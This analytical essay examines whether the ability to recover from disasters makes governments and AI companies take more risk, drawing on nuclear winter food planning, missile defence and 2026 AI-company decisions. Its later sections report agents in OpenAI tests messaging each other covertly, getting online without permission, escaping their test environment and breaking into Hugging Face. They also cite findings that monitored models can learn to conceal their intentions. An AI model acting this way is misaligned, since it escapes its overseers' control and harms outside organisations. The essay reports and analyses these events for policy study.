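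Governments seem to give nuclear winter little weight when they set nuclear policy. NTI describes the consequences of nuclear use as "only incidental" to nuclear policy over the past forty years, and *Long Term Consequences and Strategic Reasoning* (Faulkner 2026) quotes the judgement that both sides ignore nuclear winter. If this is right, preparing to survive a nuclear winter could hardly make governments less cautious today, because they are not taking the resulting famine into account. Preparation would be more likely to reduce their caution if they started to take the famine seriously.

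### Would food reserves encourage nuclear war?

Storing enough food for everyone to survive a nuclear winter would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would push up prices and leave more people hungry now. The alternative is to produce food that needs little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates what the world would gain from researching and planning for these foods. It also makes a rare attempt to estimate the size of the moral hazard.

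Denkenberger and colleagues used the 1980s to estimate the moral hazard of food preparations. After scientists discovered nuclear winter, the expected death toll of a full-scale war rose from hundreds of millions to billions, roughly a tenfold increase, which they call 1,000 percent. Nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20 percent before the Cold War ended. They assumed that this cut reduced the potential damage by only about 10 percent, because governments would aim their least important warheads at less populated places. Dividing 10 percent by 1,000 percent gives an elasticity of 0.01, so a 1 percent change in expected damage changes the arsenals' destructive effect by 0.01 percent in the opposite direction. They concluded that moral hazard would cancel about 1 percent of the benefit of food preparations.

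Their published model allows for uncertainty around this number. One version, based partly on a survey of researchers, assumes that moral hazard cancels 1 to 10 percent of the benefit in a full-scale nuclear war, with an average of 4 percent. The other, based on one co-author's judgements, assumes 0.1 to 1 percent, with an average of 0.4 percent. Its estimates are lower because the Soviet Union's financial collapse could explain part of the cut in arsenals.

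Dividing the percentages is misleading when the changes are this large. Damage that rises tenfold goes up by 900 percent, but it has to fall by only 90 percent to return to where it started. Logarithms treat the rise and the fall as equal in size. With the same figures, the elasticity becomes

ln(0.9) / ln(10) = −0.105 / 2.303 ≈ −0.05

The response is therefore about five times as strong as the published calculation suggests. This is within the range of the survey-based version and well above the range of the other version.

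Even so, larger arsenals would offset little of the benefit of preparing. Suppose food preparations reduced the expected damage of a war by 30 percent, from 100 to 70. With an elasticity of 0.05, governments would respond by making their arsenals about 1.6 percent more destructive, which would raise the expected damage to about 71. That would offset about 4 percent of the benefit.

More seriously, leaders may never have believed in the tenfold increase. CIA analysts thought Soviet leaders expected more cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on Earth. If leaders raised their own estimates of the damage only slightly, the same cut in arsenals would imply that they responded much more strongly to a given change in expected damage. The table shows the offset under different assumptions, again for preparations that reduce damage by 30 percent.

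| Rise in the damage leaders expected | Fall in arsenals' destructive effect due to nuclear winter | Elasticity (size) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Tenfold | 5% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Twofold | 10% | 0.15 | 13% |
| One-fifth | 10% | 0.58 | 53% |
| Any | None | 0 | 0% |

The fall in arsenals is just as hard to attribute. Weinberger reported that the United States had already cut its number of weapons by about 30 percent in roughly twenty years, and their total explosive yield by nearly three-quarters. If the number had kept falling at that rate, it would have dropped another 12 percent in seven years without any discovery about the climate. The Soviet arsenal was still growing in the early 1980s, so its later decline reversed a trend, but Gorbachev's other reasons for disarming could explain that.

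### Can anyone know this number?

One critic of the estimate argues that nobody can calculate the moral hazard of food preparations, because we don't know how much of the cut in arsenals came from fear of nuclear winter, or how large the cut would have been if governments had also been preparing to feed survivors. The critic also rejects the assumption that leaders in a crisis would hardly think about famine in other countries. Fear of a global disaster might hold them back without their noticing, partly by sustaining the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

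This last objection matters because the estimate is based on the size of arsenals, which governments decide over years. The estimate includes no evidence about how likely leaders are to start a war. Scouras and his co-authors share some of the concern. They list food stocks, seed banks and migration plans as possible protection against nuclear winter, but warn that these could affect deterrence and say governments should understand this effect before changing policy.

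We can still calculate how large the moral hazard would have to be to do net harm. In the survey-based version, about $100 million of research and planning reduces the long-term harm from a full-scale war by 30 percent on average. The chance of war would have to rise by 43 percent to cancel that benefit, for example from 0.6 to 0.86 percent a year. Even without knowing the exact increase, someone who expects a few percent should support the preparations, and someone who finds such a large rise plausible should oppose them. But the calculation leaves out the people whom the explosions would kill. Better food supplies can't save them, so any increase in the chance of war leaves them worse off.

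Defenders of food preparations also point to dangers besides nuclear war. A huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could darken the sky too, and preparing for them does not make them more likely. Resilient foods could also help after extreme weather or crop disease. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore assume less moral hazard for disasters that destroy about a tenth of the world's food production, averaging 2 percent in one version and 0.04 percent in the other.

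This reply only partly solves the problem, because Denkenberger and colleagues consider full-scale nuclear war more likely than either a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact. If three-quarters of the benefit comes from nuclear war and moral hazard offsets 20 percent of that part, it offsets 15 percent of the total benefit. Some preparations for an AI disaster, such as food reserves and backup power, would also help after earthquakes or storms. A plan useful only for recovering from an AI takeover would not have this extra benefit.

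### Missile defence and the war that nobody has fought

A missile shield lowers the expected loss only for the country it protects, which makes it similar to private recoverability. It is a weaker natural experiment than nuclear winter because governments decide whether to build one. A country that expects to fight is more likely to want a shield, so it may fight more often than other countries even if the shield doesn't affect its decisions.

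In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Weinberger presented it as an answer to nuclear winter. He argued that even a modest defence, by destroying warheads in flight, might protect the climate more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept. He also argued that it would make a Soviet attack less likely, because Soviet planners could no longer be sure of succeeding. Critics expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles to get through. Weinberger replied that it had quadrupled its weapons since a 1972 treaty restricted missile defences, so leaving America exposed had not restrained it. That is a fair point against relying on vulnerability, but it doesn't show that missile defence would have slowed the Soviet build-up.

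Zubok describes how the plan affected Soviet thinking before any shield existed. Soviet designers worked out about 200 possible responses, narrowed them to 30 and estimated that these would cost only a tenth as much as the American programme. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Reagan would not give up testing missile defences in space, though these defences might never have worked. But Gorbachev also used the prospect of an expensive new arms race to persuade his colleagues to disarm.

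### Israel's Iron Dome

Israel has used missile defence in war far more than most countries. Its Iron Dome system, in service since 2011, shoots down short-range rockets heading for populated areas. The Israeli military usually says the system stops about 90 percent of the rockets it targets, though some outside analysts have disputed such figures. If the military is right, enemies would have to fire ten times as many rockets at those areas to cause the same damage as they would without it.

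| Fighting in Gaza | Length | Iron Dome in use? | Large ground invasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 to January 2009 | 22 days | No | Yes |
| November 2012 | 8 days | Yes | No |
| July to August 2014 | 50 days | Yes | Yes |
| May 2021 | 11 days | Yes | No |
| From October 2023 | About two years | Yes | Yes |

The fighting in 2012 and 2021 is the best evidence that a shield can prevent escalation. Militants fired about 1,500 rockets in 2012 and more than 4,000 in 2021, but few Israelis died, and the government could agree to a ceasefire without sending in a large ground force. Israel invaded in 2014 and 2023 because of threats that Iron Dome could not stop. In 2014 it wanted to destroy tunnels under its border, and in October 2023 Hamas fighters crossed the border and killed about 1,200 people.

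Iron Dome may also have made it easier for Israel to start a fight. Israel began rounds of fighting in November 2012, August 2022 and May 2023 by killing militant commanders, knowing that rockets would follow. That fits the recovery hypothesis, but Israel had also killed militant leaders before it had the system. Both effects could be real, because a government that expects little damage has less reason to avoid a limited clash and less reason to end it with an invasion. Five conflicts are too few to separate Iron Dome's influence from that of different governments, different enemies and American pressure.

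Israeli public opinion provides little evidence that protection makes people more willing to fight. The Peace Index, a regular poll, found that about 94 percent of Jewish Israelis supported the 2009 operation, before Iron Dome was deployed, and about 95 percent supported the 2014 operation, after it was. Support was already so high that it could hardly rise. Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff found in a 2014 study that right-wing parties won 2 to 6 percentage points more of the vote in places within range of rockets from Gaza. If feeling threatened makes voters more hawkish, a shield that makes them feel safe could make them less hawkish. But the study measured exposure to rockets, and residents of a protected town may still feel threatened when sirens sound.

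### Israel, Iran and the United States

Israel uses other systems, such as Arrow, against long-range ballistic missiles, and American forces have helped defend it. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel after an Israeli strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. President Biden urged Israel to treat this as a victory, and Israel responded with a small strike several days later. If hundreds of Israelis had died, Israel's leaders would have found it much harder to respond so mildly.

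In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles in twelve days and killed around 30 people in Israel. Israeli leaders had reason to expect that their defences would keep losses tolerable, so the attack fits the recovery hypothesis. But they also feared that Iran would build a nuclear weapon, and earlier Israeli attacks had weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. We therefore can't tell whether Israel would have attacked without its missile defences.

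Defences may also have helped to end that war. After American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. American and Qatari forces intercepted almost all of them, nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. The warning matters as much as the interception because it suggests that Iran did not want to provoke a larger response.

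The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. CNN had reported that American forces used about a quarter of their advanced THAAD interceptors during the 2025 war. If the two governments had attacked mainly because they trusted missile defence, using so many interceptors should have made them more hesitant, unless they thought Iran had lost even more of its ability to strike back. Iran also fired at Gulf states that hosted American forces but had not joined the attack. Like the neighbour without shelters in the earlier nuclear example, these states faced danger from a decision made by better-protected countries.

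A company that could reliably shut down its own escaped AI systems would be in a similar position. It might release risky systems more often because it expected to contain most failures, and it might respond less drastically when a failure occurred. Whether the public benefited would depend on how many people outside the company the shutdown protected.

### The dispute over the Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield over the whole United States, which he later named the Golden Dome. In May he put its cost at $175 billion. Earlier American homeland defences were meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, but this one would also defend against Russia and China. The two countries jointly called the project deeply destabilising.

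They object partly because a limited shield works best for a country that strikes first. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads that can reach the United States, and the shield can stop 100. If the rival launches them all, 300 get through. But if the United States attacks first and destroys 80 percent of them, only 80 remain, and the shield can stop them all. Even if American leaders do not plan to attack, the rival has a reason to build more warheads or to launch early in a crisis.

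Russia has cited missile defence as its reason for developing new weapons, including some that President Putin said in 2018 could evade American interceptors. Such responses could offset much of a shield's benefit even if the United States took no additional risk. But a government may use a rival's shield to justify weapons it wanted anyway. China's rapid nuclear build-up began around 2020, several years before Trump announced the Golden Dome, so that project can't have started it, though earlier American defences may have contributed.

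Supporters argue that a missile shield would give leaders more time to think. A president who receives a warning of five incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether it is real, and may fear losing the country's own missiles by waiting. If the shield could probably stop all five, the president could wait to see whether anything landed. This could prevent a war started by a false alarm or an accidental launch. The shield would help much less if the warning showed hundreds of missiles, because it could not stop them all and the president would face nearly the same pressure as without it.

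## What AI developers say about recovery and what they do

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company released weaker AI systems before stronger ones to minimise situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right". The strategy assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to correct, so it requires believing only that people can recover from minor failures.

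The evidence about AI developers is mostly public statements by people who are also selling products, raising money and lobbying governments, whereas historians can check what Cold War leaders said against some of their secret papers. What developers do is more informative than what they say, and they had more to react to in 2026 because AI agents being tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

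### Mistakes that teach and mistakes that end everything

In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, a language model that now looks very weak, and held back the full version for about nine months. In March 2025 the company explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which seemed to call for great caution with early systems. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of more capable systems and thought the way to make each one safe was to learn from the one before.

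Of all the developers' statements, this statement comes closest to what the recovery hypothesis predicts. OpenAI came to see mistakes as more correctable and became more willing to risk them. But it gave this account years later. Between GPT-2 and its first commercial product in 2020, OpenAI also set up a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, so money could explain the change just as well.

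Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about aircraft in May 2024. Nobody could have made long-haul jets safe before the jet engine existed, he wrote, and engineers made them safe through decades of gradual improvement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that July that openly released models would be safer because more people could examine them. But a company can't recall a model that anyone may download, so Meta could learn from a harmful release but not undo it. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was already wary of learning from accidents in January 2023, when he told Time that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things".

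The same leaders have also described mistakes that nobody could correct. In January 2023, a month before his remark about having one shot, Altman said the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". That May, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, told American governors in 2017 that by the time regulators reacted to AI it would be too late. He has also given a reason to accept risk that doesn't depend on recovery. When he launched a new xAI model in July 2025, he said he expected AI to turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

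It is consistent to believe that developers can learn from early mistakes and that later ones could be impossible to recover from. But it is hard to know when mistakes stop being recoverable, and none of these statements includes a way to tell.

None of them predicts that humanity would recover from losing control of AI, either. When the leaders are optimistic, it is mostly about prevention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed and that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. In the terms used earlier, he expects a low p and says little about L.

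The best-known surveys of AI researchers don't measure belief in recovery. In one from late 2023, which covered 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another, which the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne cite in *AI Safety*, 36 percent agreed at least weakly that AI could cause a disaster on the level of a full-scale nuclear war within a century. Combining the two results wouldn't show how likely researchers think recovery is, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Estimating that would require the same researcher's probabilities for both a disaster of that size and a permanent one. For example, a researcher who gave 10 percent to the first and 5 percent to the second would expect humanity to recover from about half of such disasters.

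### Shelters and Mars

Several leaders have prepared to survive a disaster. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had stocked guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. The disasters he had in mind included an attack by AI. Reid Hoffman, who later sat on OpenAI's board, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had a similar refuge. Zuckerberg has a large underground shelter at his estate in Hawaii, though he has compared it to a basement.

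These refuges would encourage risk-taking with AI only if their owners expected the refuges to protect them from an AI catastrophe. Altman doesn't seem to expect that. In October 2023, he told the Wall Street Journal that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. Owning a shelter is also weak evidence of what a billionaire expects, because it costs them so little.

According to a 2017 article in Vanity Fair, Musk told Hassabis that one reason to colonise Mars was to have a refuge from a hostile AI, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there. If Musk accepted this, losing confidence in the refuge did not keep him out of the industry, since he later helped found OpenAI and then xAI.

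The clearest link between a shelter and a decision to release AI comes from Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which reports that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. He expected governments to fight over the technology and wanted to protect the scientists. But Sutskever was one of OpenAI's more cautious leaders, and his plan seems to have reflected fear more than it gave him confidence. He helped run OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, and left in 2024 to found a company devoted to building it safely.

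### The argument for accepting small failures

Gradual release could reduce the total harm even if it causes more accidents. Suppose a flaw in a company's method would cause a loss of 100 in a powerful system. If the company releases a weaker system first, there is a 60 percent chance that the flaw appears there, at a cost of 5, and the company fixes it. The expected loss falls from 100 to

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 43

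The benefit of gradual release depends on the flaw appearing early and on the company acting when it does. If the company properly fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the expected loss is 73. If the flaw never appears in weak systems, gradual release has no benefit.

Supporters also point out that testing before release can't replace experience. Some of the evidence comes from Häggström (2025), who notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that no finite number of tests can cover every situation that will arise in use, and that people keep discovering new abilities in models for months after their release. But he concludes that developers cannot show their models are safe, so they shouldn't release them at the current level of risk.

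He also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance that AI development causes human extinction. If companies applied that limit to every new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or just under half. Likewise, a developer who accepts a 2 percent chance of a recoverable catastrophe with each release, because humanity would rebuild, should expect to cause one eventually.

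Gradual release may also make it harder to turn back. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder AI is to remove. A society that has adopted AI step by step has learned more about its dangers, but its hospitals, banks and power companies may no longer be able to operate without it.

### No second try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers won't be able to learn from accidents with AI systems strong enough to overpower humanity. Developers can experiment safely only on weaker systems. Sooner or later they will run one that is strong enough, and their methods must then work the first time, because if the methods fail, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the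 ground but can't reach once it has gone wrong in flight.

The usual reply is that there may be no single leap from safe systems to deadly ones. If each system is only slightly stronger than the one before, most of what developers learned from the earlier system should still apply. They could also use systems they already trust to monitor newer ones. And governments, companies and other AI systems would be prepared for a system that had just become able to do serious harm.

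This reply assumes that dangerous systems misbehave while they are still weak. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, repeats the worry that a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to win, and so give no warning.

The incidents of 2026 give the gradualists some support. OpenAI's agents broke rules before they were strong enough to escape for good, and they did so openly enough for investigators to reconstruct what they had done. Some agents also recorded doubts about whether their actions were allowed. But a system that successfully hid its intentions would not appear in any record of incidents. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to conceal its intentions, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

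Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also shows a limit of the recovery hypothesis. Expecting to recover couldn't make a developer reckless if it fully accepted their argument, and even a developer that rejects the argument can do so because it thinks disaster is unlikely, without believing that anyone would recover from one.

### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if a serious failure is certain, preventing small failures may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Giving her chalk when she is four feet up lets her climb higher, so she dies from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, safety work may postpone the first serious AI failure until systems are more powerful. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

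Suppose the damage a failure would cause starts at 1 and doubles every year. Without safety work, the first failure comes in year 3 and causes damage of 8. Safety work delays it to year 6, when it causes damage of 64. The work would lower the expected damage only if it also had a more than 87.5 percent chance of preventing failure altogether.

The calculation counts only the first failure. If developers carry on after the failure in year 3, a second one may follow in year 6, bringing the total damage to 72 instead of 64. So an early failure helps only if it changes what people do next. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack worse, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They answer that AI differs because nobody can be sure that the larger disasters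 will come anyway.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt another reply, that safety may improve faster than danger grows. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing all harm takes precision that causing harm does not. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a brief lapse in safety would do more damage the later it came.

Their argument assumes, however, that capabilities keep growing until something fails. With pacing, that assumption no longer holds, so delaying a failure by three years need not make it worse, and people get three more years without one.

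Cappelen and colleagues also consider mitigation, or limiting the damage once a failure has happened. They object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs only if these "encourage faster development of more powerful AI systems", which is the recovery hypothesis. They are also concerned that mitigation may make the timing of failure less predictable. In the example above, a failure that is certain to come in year 4 causes damage of 16. If it is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 6, the average damage is 34, although the average date is the same. They don't explain why mitigation would spread out the dates, so this part of the argument is weaker.

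In later work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research, though they stress that they do not want anyone to cause accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that the plan would work, because the accident would have to be frightening enough to unite governments but mild enough to recover from. If an AI system kills a few people, companies that profit from AI can call the accident a fixable glitch, and if a system nearly destroys humanity, a ban may come too late.

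### What the companies' own rules measure

The largest AI companies have published rules on which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop. Most set thresholds by how severe the harm would be. Anthropic's original 2023 policy covered catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used similar figures. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework covers abilities that could lead to severe harm.

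Some of the rules also mention whether harm can be undone. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses several criteria to decide which dangers to track, including whether the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's framework, also from 2025, defines catastrophic outcomes as devastating and potentially irreversible. On paper, at least, both companies treat irreversibility as a reason for extra care, but they use it to choose which dangers to watch, not to set how much risk they will accept. None of these policies allows a company to take a larger risk because people could recover from the result.

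Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, it loosened its rules by narrowing the conditions for delay. Under the new version, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic would hold back when necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

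Under the new condition, Anthropic might decline to pause if a competitor was close behind, even if it thought a disaster would be permanent. Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10 percent, because its staff and computing power would move elsewhere. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that all the companies had given in to the same incentives.

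### What OpenAI did after the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. The same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

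The incident followed smaller ones, so it is a good test of whether developers learn from small accidents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online, and within days they were attacking Hugging Face.

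OpenAI had recovered from the first accident without understanding it. The people who led the repair did not know about the agents' message board, so they treated a sign of misaligned AI as an ordinary security fault. This corresponds to the flaw in the earlier example that appears early but that the company only partly fixes. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

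The incident also exposes a gap in the argument for gradual release. Developers learn from gradual release about the models the public uses, which may not be their most dangerous ones. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and the company had not applied all the safeguards that protect its customers to these internal tests. It later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when it ran them with the public version's instructions and software.

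OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It stopped the tests, isolated the research model and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. But a week later Altman was in Washington to push for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes stricter isolation of test environments and new monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. According to OpenAI's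 *Path to Astra*, the large training run restarted on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its full report on the incident.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might cross the highest risk threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own framework, which required the company to pause. So OpenAI paused because of a rule that predated the incident, as well as fear of another one.

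Outsiders can't easily verify a pause like OpenAI's two-week halt to frontier model training. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese business report, describes the suspicion that laboratories could cite safety to explain training runs that had produced disappointing results. OpenAI was under financial pressure. Its quarterly revenue had grown 18 percent to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were unhappy that it was falling behind Anthropic. This pressure could also have made a real pause more costly, so it doesn't show whether this one was sincere.

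### The calls for pacing

More than 1,000 technology workers responded to the summer's incidents by asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. Amodei joined them in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. One is that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make it advance faster than people could learn to control it. The other is the Hugging Face incident.

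Amodei thought the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage, but he argued that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the whole internet and keep control of them, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was asking readers to judge the incident by what it revealed about future systems instead of by how easy the recovery had been.

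He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were so weak that studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Late pauses also do better in Bostrom's timing model, for a similar reason.

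Amodei proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, coordination with governments such as China's. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would accept such evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but he expected research to continue and thought companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would do little about accidents like OpenAI's, which happened before release. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also supported the call.

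At the end of November, Amodei added an outline for legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. It had postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

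Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He does not argue that humanity could recover if companies failed to do so.

### Does belief in recovery explain any of this?

Competition explains the companies' largest decisions better than expecting to recover does. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause by tying it to its lead over rivals. By September it was ahead, and it then called for everyone to slow down. A leader has more room to wait, as some of the race models predict. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was also preparing to go public and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. A coordinated slowdown could protect its position, and looking responsible might please investors. But the same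 motives would also have given Anthropic a reason to keep training its next model on schedule, and it did not do so.

A low estimate of the danger would explain why the companies keep building. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi argues that Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Someone who believes this has little need to believe that the world would recover from a catastrophe. However, Amodei's earlier estimate of the danger, 10 to 25 percent, was not low, so he must also think that the benefits are very large or that others would build the technology anyway.

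Amodei's change of position is the clearest sign that severity matters. He became more cautious as he came to expect greater damage from a failure, so he might become less cautious if he expected less damage. But he also thought failure was becoming more likely, and he wrote when his company was ahead, so his essays don't show how much severity alone affected his position.

Belief in recovery better explains how companies handle small failures. Developers routinely test a system, find a fault, repair it and carry on, which makes sense only if they expect to be able to repair each fault. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, its staff presumably thought they could deal with whatever happened next. Developers could keep working this way on much more powerful systems even if no executive believed that humanity could survive an AI takeover.

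Belief in recovery can also remove only the restraint that developers already exercise, which limits its effect today. If it had removed all of Anthropic's recent restraint on training, the company would have started its next model about six weeks earlier, or 12 percent of a year. OpenAI's two-week pause is 4 percent. These figures leave out testing, monitoring and models that the companies have kept from the public, so total restraint is larger. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping.

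### Evidence from inside the companies

Each explanation predicts something different about what would make a company slow down, and about what its internal records would contain.

| Explanation | What would slow the company down | What its records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in recovery | News that a disaster would be harder to recover from | Estimates of recoverability, and plans that change after the estimates do |
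| Competition | A larger lead, or rivals slowing down | Release dates that move with rivals' announcements |
| Money | Less pressure from investors and customers | Release dates that move with fundraising and sales |
| Low estimate of danger | Evidence that failure is more likely | Low forecasts of failure, with little discussion of what would follow one |

The most useful records would be risk assessments that estimate the chance of a disaster and the chance of recovering from it separately. If executives approve a riskier system after the estimated chance of recovery rises, while the estimated chance of disaster and the company's lead over its rivals stay the same, belief in recovery is a likely cause.

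A drill could also show whether a company's executives take more risk because they expect to be able to recover. Suppose the company tests whether it can shut down all copies of its own model within an hour, and the test fails. The executives now have a new reason to think that losing control would be hard to reverse, although the model is no more likely to misbehave than before. If they postpone the next release until the shutdown works, they were relying on being able to recover. If they fix the shutdown system but keep the same release date, something else determines their schedule. Evaluators with employee-like access could record the executives' estimates of how likely recovery is before the drill and compare their plans afterwards.

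## Governments, resilience policy and who pays for an AI disaster

AI companies choose when to release their systems, but governments have more control over what happens after a failure. They can fund backup systems, rehearse for emergencies and decide whether the company or the public pays for the damage. These choices also affect how careful companies are beforehand.

### Resilience as a backup

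*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps from an AI system to a disaster. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Limits on AI development and release act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to do more about the other three, by preventing dangerous uses, defending against the initial harm and remedying the damage. If terrorists used AI to attack a power grid, for example, better detection of intruders might stop them early, and AI tools that find and fix software flaws might protect the grid. If the attack succeeded, backup generators and rehearsed repairs would limit the damage.

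Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation to supplement limits on AI, not replace them. They expect limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Users can also strip the safeguards from some models, and thieves can steal others. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the same ideas, calls resilience a backup plan for when safeguards fail.

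However, Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they spread. The recovery hypothesis is that adaptation would lead developers and governments to change these. Bernardi and colleagues partly welcome such a response, since they hope adaptation will make it safer to release models openly. Suppose adaptation halves the expected damage from each open model, and a government then allows twice as many. Total expected damage is unchanged, an offset of 100 percent, but the public has twice as many useful models.

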